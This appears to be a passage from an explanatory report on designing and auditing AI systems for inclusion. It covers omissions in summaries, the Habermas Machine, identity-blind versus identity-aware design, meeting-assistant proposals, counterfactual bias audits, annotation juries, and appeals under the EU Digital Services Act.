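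Summaries can also omit an opinion for reasons unrelated to how many people hold it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that models may under-represent speakers according to when they speak in a debate. In a meeting, this could disadvantage a junior who waits for her seniors to finish. The paper tests whether summarising smaller parts first, then the whole, reduces the problem. Summaries can also credit the wrong person. In an example from *OSynth* (2026), a summary named a Ryan when nobody of that name was in the meeting. The system identified the right person once it could recognise the participants' voices and had a list of the team's jargon.

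People rarely choose how a model summarises them, and an omission is harder to notice than a misquotation. Someone who attended a meeting can read the minutes and object, but a person who sent one of 1,000 comments to a ministry may never see the summary. If it leaves out her comment, an official who reads only the summary will not know the comment existed.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known evidence that AI can take account of dissent is an experiment that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Science* in 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought citizens should settle political questions by reasoning together. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several statements for the group, and another predicted how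 each member would rank them. A voting rule used these predictions to choose a statement. The members then criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. An analysis of the texts found that the revised statements incorporated dissenters' criticisms while respecting the majority's position.

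This result is compatible with the poor representation of minorities in summaries of 1,000 opinions. In a group of five, a lone dissenter provides a fifth of the input, so the drafting model can easily take her view into account. She can also read the draft and object before it is final, which the people whose opinions went into the large summaries could not do. Nobody has directly compared the effects of group size and the chance to object, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference. If the chance to object matters most, large consultations could send a draft back to participants, although a model would then have to summarise a thousand criticisms.

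Critics have questioned whether the process deserves its name. Group members wrote to a machine rather than to one another, so nobody had to answer a dissenter or hear why she disagreed. Goldberg and colleagues describe Habermas's ideal as free deliberation aimed at mutual understanding, but people can all accept a statement without understanding one another. Supporters could reply that many people would never have had the conversation otherwise, and that a lone junior may find it easier to write to a machine than to argue with three seniors.

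A more serious worry for minorities is the system's goal of finding wording that the group will endorse. A dissenter may endorse a statement because it mentions her concern in passing, and a very small minority may be unable to affect the wording even when the decision affects it most. That may be acceptable when a group only wants to find out what it agrees on. But an official planning a bus route needs to learn from a summary that sixty people would be unable to board, even if the other 940 would not endorse a statement that mentions it.

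## Designing help without singling people out

Ignoring what sets people apart can deepen their disadvantage, and so can drawing attention to it. Martha Minow (1990) called this the dilemma of difference in *Making All the Difference*, a book on American law. For example, an official might learn that wheelchair users cannot board a new bus. She could keep the bus on the grounds that it treats every passenger alike, but they would still be unable to board. She could run a separate van, but they would have to book it a day ahead while their neighbours just turn up at the stop.

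Schools face the dilemma in bilingual and special education, two of the examples in *Making All the Difference*. A child who speaks little English may learn almost nothing in an ordinary class, but a separate class can mark her as slow. Johnson explains in a review of the book that courts face the same dilemma, because a judge who orders equal treatment ignores the circumstances that produced the inequality, while one who orders special treatment labels the plaintiff as different and may confirm the assumptions that caused the harm.

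Minow thought the dilemma came from norms that people had chosen. Someone counts as different only by comparison with a norm, and those who fit the norm rarely notice that it was a choice. The wheelchair users need special arrangements only because the city bought buses with steps. If it buys buses with ramps, they can board like everyone else and nobody has to keep a list of them. Anyone who designs an inclusion assistant has to work out which disadvantages can be removed in the same way, by changing the service for everyone.

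### Identity-blind and identity-aware design

An identity-blind assistant ignores traits such as race, gender and disability when deciding how to treat someone, while an identity-aware one uses them to find or correct a disadvantage.

The best argument for blindness is that the label itself often causes the harm, as it did with the essay feedback in Tan and colleagues' study. A blind assistant also has no reason to infer a person's culture from their surname, and nobody has to give an employer a list of who is gay or disabled. This position rests on a liberal idea of equality, in which people have rights as individuals, whatever groups they belong to. Outsiders can also test whether an assistant is blind by changing only the label on an input and checking whether the treatment stays the same.

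Defenders of identity-aware design reply that supposedly neutral design already favours some people. Captioning software that handles every voice in the same way still makes more mistakes with some accents, and a company that records nobody's accent will not find out. Ward's law article *On Difference and Equality* discusses theorists who make the general argument, including Minow and Sheila Foster, who wanted institutions to value the contributions of people who differ from the majority. Another, Christine Littleton, criticised the usual idea of equality for a "mathematical fallacy", the assumption that only things that are the same can be equal. Duan and colleagues argue that workplace software that takes gender into account when analysing meetings can reveal inequities that a generic analysis misses.

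The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can measure by identity without treating people by identity. It can check whether its captions fail more often for Indian speakers, then improve the software for everybody without telling the assistant who anyone is. A strict defender of blindness may still object to collecting the data, but without some data nobody can show that an assistant is blind, because a model can pick up identity from dialect and other hints.

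### The federal order on "woke AI"

The United States government has taken a position close to the identity-blind one in this dispute. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology and defines DEI to include discrimination by race or sex, manipulation of how races and sexes appear in a model's output, and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

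One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when people asked for pictures. This is a fair criticism of careless identity-aware design, since what those men looked like is a matter of fact. But the order does not require models to ignore identity, and its definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex. An agency's meeting assistant could therefore probably report that men had interrupted women eleven times, but it might break the rule if it added, unasked, that the cause was unconscious bias. The order does not mention meetings, so it is uncertain how officials would decide such a case.

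The order covers only what the government buys, and agencies were still putting it into practice in autumn 2026. The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must at least ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user materials, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They can also ask for the results of bias tests. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo in which a Pentagon official calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract wording. Private companies can still choose either approach, although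 a firm that sells one product to everybody may build it to the government's terms.

### What thirty AI professionals imagined

Duan and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work in AI (22 women, seven men and one non-binary person) about the difficulties women have in mostly male teams and what software could do about them. Nobody built or tested a system, and the researchers call the proposals speculative, so the interviews are evidence of what people want and fear, not of what works.

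One man recalled a female developer suggesting a change to a model's input, which the team didn't take up. Ten minutes later a male engineer proposed something similar, and the team discussed it seriously. Another man described a tester who raised an urgent safety concern in a meeting and was met with indifference. When she raised it again one-to-one, it turned out to be valid.

Interviewees wanted software that would trace ideas to whoever raised them first, keep count of who interrupts whom, and quietly remind the chair that someone had not spoken. Some wanted an assistant that would pause a meeting after repeated interruptions. One imagined smart glasses that would whisper cues to a woman who had been silent, and others wanted a filter to strengthen women's voices on calls. Outside meetings, they wanted a partner for rehearsing difficult conversations, an editor that would make polite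 messages more direct, and a mentor that would keep a record of what they had learned. One woman was already using ChatGPT to prepare for meetings.

Several of these ideas put more of the burden on the women than on the men who interrupt them. A filter that makes a woman's voice stronger doesn't change her colleagues' habit of ignoring soft voices. One interviewee also suggested that software could check whether hesitant wording invites interruptions. That may be worth knowing, but the obvious advice would be for women to talk differently.

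The interviewees also had fears. One woman worried about a "Big Brother" that would grade people's language. Several men would accept monitoring only if it had a clear purpose, everyone knew about it and nobody used it for discipline. Others expected that a live warning would embarrass both the interrupter and the person interrupted, or that a female-sounding agent would attract stereotypes. One researcher said that men in her own experiment had made sexist jokes about such an agent. Some doubted that software could change anyone's mind. One man's remark that men are "more authoritative in technical discussions" is an example of the kind of belief it would have to change.

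Sixteen of the 22 women worked in academic research, while all seven men worked in industry. Differences between the women's and men's answers may therefore be due to differences between universities and companies.

### Helping women without patronising them

Duan and colleagues draw four design tensions from the interviews, one of which is that software aimed only at women can make it seem that they need fixing and give them extra work. The researchers propose tools that take account of gender but present the results as help for the whole team. They also want such tools to get the majority to do more, and point to software for multilingual groups that prompts native speakers to accommodate everyone else. This follows Minow's approach of changing the norm.

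Presenting a tool as help for the team can, however, hide its purpose. One man advised against calling it a gender equity measure and preferred to tie it to "engineering principles". His colleagues would then agree to a system for tracking team performance and get one that counts interruptions by gender. If they found out, they would have good reason to distrust it, and might well blame the women. It would be more honest to tell the team that the tool counts all interruptions and is there partly because men interrupt women more. This draws attention to gender again, but as a pattern in the meeting rather than a weakness in the women.

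### Giving the agent a gender

Duan and colleagues suggest using gendered agents mainly in private, for instance as mentors, because people put a female-coded agent in the same double bind as an assertive woman. In a meeting, everyone present would absorb the stereotype.

Giving help privately gives up the one setting in which an experiment found a benefit. In Hwang and Won's study, women who were the only woman in their group had more ideas when the assistant had a female voice, but the men heard that voice too. Privacy also limits a stereotype without removing it, since thousands of people might each have a nurturing mentor that sounds like a woman. One interviewee said that some women are offended by what others find empowering, so letting users choose the voice would at least avoid imposing a designer's idea of femininity on them.

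### Reports on a group of one

Duan and colleagues propose that tools report on the whole team by default, so that support doesn't turn into surveillance. Figures about individuals would stay private or go only to the facilitator. Messages to the group would mention roles instead of names and include a suggestion, such as inviting others in or rotating turns. They reason that people who feel watched will be less willing to speak.

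One of the paper's sample messages is that men are dominating 70% of the conversation. Whether 70% is domination depends on how many men and women are in the room. One interviewee's team had eight men and two women. If the men talked for 70% of a meeting, each man would average 8.75% of the time and each woman 15%, so the women would have more than an equal share. Equal shares are not always the right target, since whoever knows most about the subject ought to talk more.

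A harder problem is that the groups are tiny. Seven of the interviewees worked in a team with only one woman, where a report that women spoke for 4% of the meeting would clearly refer to her. Statisticians often publish nothing about groups below a minimum size, such as five. That rule would protect the lone woman's privacy, but the tool would then overlook exactly the people Kanter called tokens. A company with thirty such teams could pool several months of figures. It might then learn that lone women lose the floor twice as often as their colleagues, without identifying any of them, but the result would come too late to help anyone make her argument in this week's meetings.

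Consent is also difficult at work because few employees feel free to refuse a tool their manager has installed. Software cannot count interruptions without recording everyone involved, and if one person objects, the others will want to know why. Duan and colleagues argue that an organisation has to explain why the tool exists, who controls it, what it records and where the results go. The facilitator is a weak point in their scheme, because the person who runs the meeting often writes the appraisals too. Deleting individual figures after each meeting would be safer than promising not to misuse them.

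### During the meeting or afterwards

Interviewees disagreed about when software should step in. A live alert might save an idea before the discussion moves on, but it shames the interrupter in public and can make the woman who was interrupted look as if she needs protection. A summary afterwards is gentler but may be useless. One woman said that by then her colleagues would already see her as the quiet one without opinions. Another pointed out that men who could correct themselves on reflection would not interrupt in the first place.

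Duan and colleagues suggest matching the response to how serious the problem is and how likely the software is to be right about it. Minor problems would go into a summary. If people kept interrupting the same person, the software would first privately message the interrupters or the facilitator. If that failed, it would show the whole group an unobtrusive cue. The team would agree on these steps in advance, which should make an alert feel less like a personal attack.

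The scheme depends on software that can recognise an interruption, but people talk at the same time for many reasons, such as agreeing, finishing a friend's sentence or misjudging a pause. Suppose voices overlap fifty times in an hour and ten of those overlaps cut somebody off. If the software catches eight of the ten but also flags eight of the other forty, half of its sixteen flags are mistaken.

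Waiting for several flags involving the same people would filter out many random errors, but not systematic ones. A person who reads captions gets the words late, so she may start talking just after a colleague has begun, and the software would record her as the interrupter. Agreeing on the rules in advance doesn't fully solve this, because in a team of seven men and one woman, the men can decide without her what counts as serious.

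### Earlier tools for balancing discussions

Duan and colleagues review several simpler tools for evening out how much people talk. Early systems showed how much each person was participating or gave feedback on people's language. They reduced dominance but helped quieter members only modestly. A later system, Meeting Mediator, used sensors and made turn-taking more equal. ScoringTalk turned participation into a game, which encouraged quiet people and restrained talkative ones but sometimes made contributions less rich. Live feedback on language helped struggling groups but risked overloading people.

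These results suggest that showing people how much they talk can change it, and they are a reason to keep live messages rare. They are weaker evidence about gender, because Duan and colleagues found no comparable system designed for women in mostly male teams. People can also take equal turns without having equal influence. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the juniors sent as many messages as the seniors, but most decisions still matched what the seniors wanted.

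A trial would also have to measure backlash, such as men taking out their annoyance with the software on the woman it helped. Counting speaking turns would not detect this. After meetings with and without alerts, researchers could ask colleagues to rate the woman's competence and how much they like working with her.

### Adapting to what people ask for

Another approach adapts to how a person likes to work, rather than to the groups they belong to. GenderMag, a method for finding software features that suit some users better than others, describes people by five traits: their motives for using technology, their confidence with it, how they take in information, how they learn, and their attitude to risk. Its invented characters are Abi, who prefers a clear process and avoids risk; Tim, who likes to explore; and Pat, who is in between. Abi's preferences are more common among women and Tim's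 among men.

Santos, Felizardo and colleagues (2025), in *Great Power Brings Great Responsibility*, had ChatGPT explain to Abi and to Tim how to submit a pull request, the usual way of proposing a change to shared code. Abi got a structured procedure with reassurance that she could reverse the steps, while Tim got a plain list and a suggestion to "tinker around" afterwards. Santos and colleagues did not test these answers on anyone. They hope future assistants will infer a user's character from behaviour.

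Few people match Abi or Tim on every trait. In *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students in Auckland use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and grouped them by a questionnaire on the five traits instead of by gender. Most students had a mixture of Abi's and Tim's traits. One, like Tim, preferred reading the code to reading Copilot's explanation, but also worried, like Abi, that a change might have altered what the program did. Even if each of the five traits had only two settings, there would be 32 combinations, and an assistant with two characters would fit only two of them.

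Kerr and colleagues found that Copilot made some students work harder in several ways. Its suggestions appeared without reasons, so cautious students had to search for explanations in long messages in a separate panel. Students could usually test a suggestion only by accepting it, then undoing it if it failed. Less confident students tended to drop their own ideas when Copilot offered a complete solution, and some felt guilty about it. Copilot also did little for students who wanted to learn from its suggestions, a problem that mostly affected people like Tim. The researchers looked for differences in 90 combinations of theme and trait and found 15. With so many comparisons and so few students, some of these differences may be due to chance.

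Their remedies are mostly options that users choose for themselves, such as a short, expandable reason beside each suggestion, or control over how much code the assistant writes at once. Nobody has yet tested whether these remove the problems. Kerr and colleagues looked at current coding tools in October 2026 and found only partial versions of these options. Claude Code, for example, has a setting for learners that explains its decisions and lets them write short parts of the program themselves.

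A stated preference is better evidence about a person than a group label, and people can state one without revealing what group they belong to. The disabled people in Taheri and colleagues' interviews already work this way. But the people who most need a different setting may be the least likely to find it. Less confident students had more trouble finding Copilot's chat panel, and some needed a researcher's help. Good defaults therefore matter more than a long menu of settings. The assistant could also ask one plain question at the start, such as whether the user wants reasons before or after the code.

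Disadvantage can also shape people's preferences. Someone who has learned to doubt herself may ask the assistant to take over, and then get less practice. It is hard to know what a designer should do, since overriding her request for her own good would be patronising. Guessing preferences from behaviour is riskier than asking, because an assistant that mistakes hesitation for low ability could give the same oversimplified answers that disabled users got in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments, even if it stored no information about gender or disability.

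Preference settings also cannot change how other people behave. Mara can ask for captions and full technical detail, but no setting will stop her colleagues from interrupting her.

### One meeting with repeated interruptions

Suppose Mara's team meets to discuss the new database, and the captions run two seconds late. In twenty minutes she loses her turn to speak four times, three of them to a colleague called Tom, and never finishes her point about the customer records. She also talks over other people twice, because she is still reading the previous sentence when they start.

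An assistant that ignores identity and only counts interruptions would report six, two of them by Mara, which looks like a lively discussion. An assistant that considers identity could announce that the team should give its deaf colleague more time. That would be closer to the truth, but she would probably hate being singled out.

Following the practices above, the manager proposes a rule before the meeting that all eight people wait for the captions to catch up before speaking. The team also agrees that the assistant will message the chair if anybody loses the floor three times, and will delete the counts afterwards. Like the ramp, the rule helps other people too, including an engineer who is joining on a bad connection. The assistant allows for the delay in its own captions, so it no longer counts Mara's two late starts as interruptions. To do this, it needs to know how slow the captions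 are and who is reading them, but not why they need them.

After the third interruption, the assistant privately messages the chair, who says, "Mara, you were telling us about the customer records." If Tom keeps interrupting, the assistant puts a small notice on the shared screen asking everyone to leave a gap before speaking. The meeting summary lists the points people did not get to finish, in wording each speaker has checked.

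It could still go wrong. If the chair is the manager who fixed the launch date, he may prefer not to act on the message. Tom may guess that Mara's difficulties led to the rule and resent her for it. Waiting for the captions slows meetings, and the team may stop waiting after a few weeks. Mara may finish every sentence and still change nothing. The team could compare a month with the rule to a month without it, looking at how often people get to finish, what Mara's colleagues think of her, and whether any of her objections changes the plan.

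## Testing an assistant and letting people contest its decisions

Mara's team could learn something about its meetings by comparing a month with the new rule to a month without it, but not about how the assistant reads her design documents. For that, her company would need a counterfactual audit. These audits are harder than they look, and a careless one can find bias where there is none or miss bias that exists. Even a careful audit measures averages, so people also need a way to object when the assistant gets their own case wrong.

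### What a sound test needs

The inputs must match in everything except the stated identity, but even then a changed answer may not show bias, because models also change their answers after unrelated edits. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed it in 14.1%.

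A tester therefore needs two baselines. Running the identical input again shows how much the answers vary by chance. Rewording the input about as much as the identity edit does shows how strongly the model reacts to any edit of that size. The first baseline cannot replace the second. Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier medical study, using 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Some edits changed gender and others changed style. In 14 combinations, the edit had more effect than chance variation between runs, but in only two of those did it also have more effect than a paraphrase.

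A model may still be biased even if a label changes its answers no more often than a paraphrase does. The researchers acknowledge that a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning, which makes the baseline too high. Counting changed answers also ignores direction. A label may push nearly all the answers the same way, while paraphrases push them in both directions. When the researchers measured direction, they found bias in Qwen3-32B. Rewriting a biography as a woman's cut the odds the model gave to "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%, although this seldom changed its final answer.

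Auditors can also shuffle identity labels to check whether differences between groups are larger than chance would produce. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (2026) examines about 31 million programs that models wrote while playing people of various genders, countries and occupations, and shuffles the identity labels among the answers to each task 1,000 times. If the answers differ no more between the real groups than between the shuffled ones, there is no sign that identity matters. An audit that finds no difference should also state the smallest effect it could have found, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* does, so that readers can judge whether the model is fair or the test was too small to detect bias.

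Testing a model for bias with only one phrasing of each identity is not enough. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested a model on a hiring task using three sets of phrasings. The model favoured female applicants with all three, by 2.4, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points respectively. An auditor who used only the first set would have reported a bias more than three times as large as one who used only the third.

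Testers also have to separate the results for each group, because opposite faults can cancel out. In the essay feedback that Tan and colleagues studied, students labelled Black got more praise and English learners got more grammar corrections, so an average over both might have looked ordinary. But with twenty groups and the usual 5% threshold, about one will look different by chance, so the tester should decide beforehand which comparisons matter most.

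Finally, the test should measure something users would miss if it were left out. The index that Upadhyay and colleagues built for answers given after a user discloses a disability is easy to compute, but chance alone raises it. Having a physicist check whether a derivation includes every step is slower but gives a more useful measure.

### An invented audit of a feedback tool

Suppose a school tests a feedback tool by running it more than once on 100 essays. Teachers count the criticisms of argument, evidence or structure that a pupil could act on. They don't know which run the comments came from.

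| Run | Substantive criticisms per essay |
|---|---|
| No label | 3.1 |
| No label, second run | 3.0 |
| Identity label added | 2.5 |

The unlabelled runs average 3.05, so the labelled essays received 0.55 fewer criticisms, a drop of 18%. The two unlabelled runs differ by only 0.1, which suggests that chance is not the explanation. But two runs can land close together by luck, so a single repeat is a rough guide. The school can do better by working out the difference for each essay and seeing how much those differences vary:

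95% interval ≈ average difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of essays. If s is 1.5, the interval for 100 essays runs from 0.26 to 0.84, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For 25 essays it would run from −0.04 to 1.14, so the result would be compatible with no effect, even though the table could look the same.

With 100 essays, the school can conclude that this version of the tool makes fewer substantive criticisms of essays like these when the prompt contains this sentence. Before it can attribute the drop to the identity in the sentence, it needs another run with an irrelevant remark instead, such as that the student takes the bus to school. If the count then falls to 2.6, most of the drop comes from adding any personal detail. The school should also try the label "White", because that label changed the feedback too in Tan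 and colleagues' study.

The audit also does not show that pupils learn less. The tool may have dropped its weakest remarks, and a pupil with two good points to work on might revise better than one with three. Or it may have dropped the one remark that mattered, such as a warning that the argument contradicts itself. The average also does not show how the loss is spread. A drop of 0.55 could mean that most essays lost a little, or that 18 essays lost every criticism and the other 82 lost none, which would be much worse for those 18 pupils.

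To measure the effect on learning, the school could randomly give some pupils comments written with the label and others comments written without it. Teachers who don't know which pupils got which would then mark the revised drafts, and perhaps the next essay. If the label is a pupil's race, the school need not wait for the results before removing it, since doing so probably does no harm. The school has more reason to wait if the label is a learning disability, because some pupils may want the adapted comments.

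### Who judges the output

The audit depends on what the teachers count as a substantive criticism, and other teachers might judge differently. People disagree more about what counts as abuse or condescension. Judges hired from the affected group notice things that others miss, as disabled people did with the backhanded compliments, but they will not supply one right answer.

The annotators who judged reclaimed slurs for Chance and colleagues agreed little with one another, partly because people in the same group have had different experiences. The researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample, because they reject the idea that a sample can represent a community with no single opinion.

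Groups differ on average in how often they want comments removed. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) estimated the probability that participants would want the same comments removed at 39% for Asian participants, 35% for Black participants and 33% for Hispanic participants. It was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual participants and 31% for everyone else. These gaps are a reason to ask a range of people, but with a gap of only two points, a platform can infer almost nothing about what someone wants removed from knowing that they are gay. Women also wanted more removals than men did without rating the comments as more toxic, so a survey of toxicity ratings alone would have missed the difference.

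A developer then has to combine the conflicting labels. Suppose ten people, three of whom use wheelchairs, judge a joke about wheelchairs. Two of the three wheelchair users call the joke abusive, and so does one of the other seven people.

| Way of combining the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Acceptable |
| Whole distribution | 30% call it abusive |
| Jury of 12 with 6 wheelchair users | About 40% call it abusive, so acceptable |
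| Jury of 12 with 9 wheelchair users | About 54% call it abusive, so abusive |

A majority label hides the disagreement. The whole distribution shows it, but doesn't show that most of the wheelchair users object. With a jury, the developer decides whose views count and how much, and the last two rows show that this decision can determine the verdict.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system of this kind, described in *Jury Learning* (2022). It learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film site predicts what its users will like. The operator chooses the make-up of the jury, for example that half its members are women. The system then draws annotators who fit, predicts their ratings, repeats this with many juries and reports a typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

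Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to compose juries. Compared with the annotators in the original data, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, and 14% of the verdicts changed. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but the new verdicts weren't necessarily better, and there may be no neutral way to tell. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a conventional filter, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

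However, the jurors' votes are predicted from data, and no member of the group reads the comment. If the data includes only a few non-binary annotators, giving their group many more seats multiplies the opinions of those few people. Weighting juries towards the groups that face most abuse may also conflict with the aim of removing fewer harmless posts by minorities. If these groups want more removals, as *Whose Judgments Count?* found, the juries will probably remove more posts, some of which may be by members of the same groups.

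A majority label is good enough where nearly everyone agrees, as they might about a direct threat. Elsewhere, keeping every individual label is safer, because a platform that stores only the majority label loses the dissenting ones, and it can still calculate a majority or a jury verdict from the full set later. The platform can also send comments with split labels to a human moderator, who still has to decide whose view should prevail.

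### Taking part in the design

People can also influence an assistant before it produces any output. Gordon and colleagues describe an earlier project, WeBuildAI, in which each person affected by a decision builds a model of their own priorities and each model gets one vote. In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this with the donors, volunteers, recipients and staff of a charity that passes surplus food to local organisations. The resulting algorithm spread donations more fairly than the staff had, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, in New Zealand, went further by collecting recordings of the Māori language from its own community, using them to build speech recognition, and keeping control of the recordings.

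Most consultation gives people much less power. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation washing", where an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They distinguish three forms of participation: as work, such as labelling data; as consultation, such as a workshop; and as justice, which requires lasting relationships and shared power. The worry is that companies get the first two with little effort and describe them as the third.

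Arnstein made much the same complaint about city programmes, and the test for tokenistic support applies here too. In WeBuildAI, different answers from the participants could have changed the result, because their models voted. In Gordon and colleagues' experiment, moderators gave non-binary people more jury seats, but no non-binary person gained a say over the moderators' choices. A platform could advertise such a jury as inclusion without speaking to anyone it was supposed to include.

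Consulting real people has limits too. Of the 54 people who answered Chance and colleagues' screening survey, 21 completed the labelling, and each received a $45 gift card. People who finish a long task about slurs may differ from those who drop out. A company that consults people can at least pay them, publish what they asked for and what it changed, and let them argue that it should not build the tool at all. If it has already signed the contract, it should tell them at the start.

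### Notice, appeal and human review

People can contest a decision only if they know about it. Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a service that removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account to give the user a statement of reasons. According to TaskUs, a company that sells moderation services, the statement should cover what the platform did and why, how it used automated tools, which rule the post broke, and how to contest the decision. A Black user whose greeting is removed should therefore learn whether software was involved, but she would not learn from the statement that the software handles her dialect badly.

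Article 20 gives users an internal complaint system. If a complaint shows that the post broke no rule, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording lets staff supervise the process without examining every complaint. On that reading, a platform could decide a user's complaint without anyone reading her post.

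A user who loses can go to court or, under Article 21, to an independent dispute body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven such bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. They argue that the fees, which the platform pays whichever side wins, reward the bodies for handling many cases rather than for handling them well. All eleven are currently free to users, but their decisions do not bind the platforms.

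Users who appeal platforms' moderation decisions often win. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they reversed their decisions in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46% at TikTok and 10% at YouTube. YouTube's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to admit them.

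People are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, so these figures are not error rates for moderation as a whole. Figures from the outside bodies need even more care. Maynard found that 85% of their decisions went against the platform. But Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) shows that 72% of that body's decisions went to the user by default, because the platform had not sent the content. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) puts the figure at 74% for the year to September 2026.

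Users who win a dispute don't always get their post back. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the final outcome matched the view of User Rights, a German dispute body, in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% on Meta's platforms. Some of the article's authors work for User Rights, so they have a stake in the subject, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to presentation.

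*EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on 30 November the Commission gave Meta four months to carry out binding commitments to make complaining easier. Under one of them, users must be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 needed before. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

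None of these rights help Mara, because the act regulates online services that host or spread users' content, and her employer's meeting assistant is not one. Her company could still copy the idea. The assistant could show her original wording beside any sentence it has altered, let her restore it with one click, and send disputes about summaries to someone other than the manager who fixed the launch date.

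### Do wrongly moderated minorities appeal?

Nobody seems to know. The published figures divide appeals by platform and by rule, not by users' race, dialect or disability. This matters because an appeal system can treat every complaint equally and still restore far fewer posts to one group:

share of wrongful removals restored = share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts by group A and 1,000 by group B. Members of A appeal 20% of the removals and members of B appeal 5%, and 60% of the appeals succeed in both groups. A gets 120 posts back and B gets 30, but the platform's report would show the same success rate for both.

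There is reason to expect such a gap, because an appeal takes time, confidence and often fluent writing in a second language. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system that makes banned users answer questions before a moderator reads their appeal. The extra step discouraged people who had posted toxic comments, as intended. But the researchers had no demographic information, and they acknowledge that people whose first language is not English may also have given up more often.

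Some people may not know that they can appeal. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* lists how platforms tell users about the outside bodies as one of five problem areas. Others may have stopped expecting an answer. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites a report by the organisation HateAid in which the success rate of internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. Appealing can also lead to a penalty. Maynard counts about 1.5 million cases in six months where YouTube suspended users for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. Many of those complaints probably were unfounded, but someone whose dialect the filter keeps misclassifying might also complain repeatedly, lose each time and be suspended.

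In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 77 hate speech removals and overturned 35. It also reviewed 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hateful, and disagreed with the platform on about 70% of them. These figures hint at how people use appeals outside the platform, but part of the difference in case numbers is technical, because the centre can view a post that is still online even if the platform sends nothing. Organisations can also file disputes, which may help people who would never complain themselves. This is harder when a post has been removed, because the organisation may never have seen it.

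A platform cannot tell from appeals alone how many people stay silent. It could have people who know the dialect or community concerned review a random sample of removed posts, whether or not anyone appealed. It could then invite the writers to state their background, and compare how often each group had acceptable posts removed, appealed, and got the posts back.
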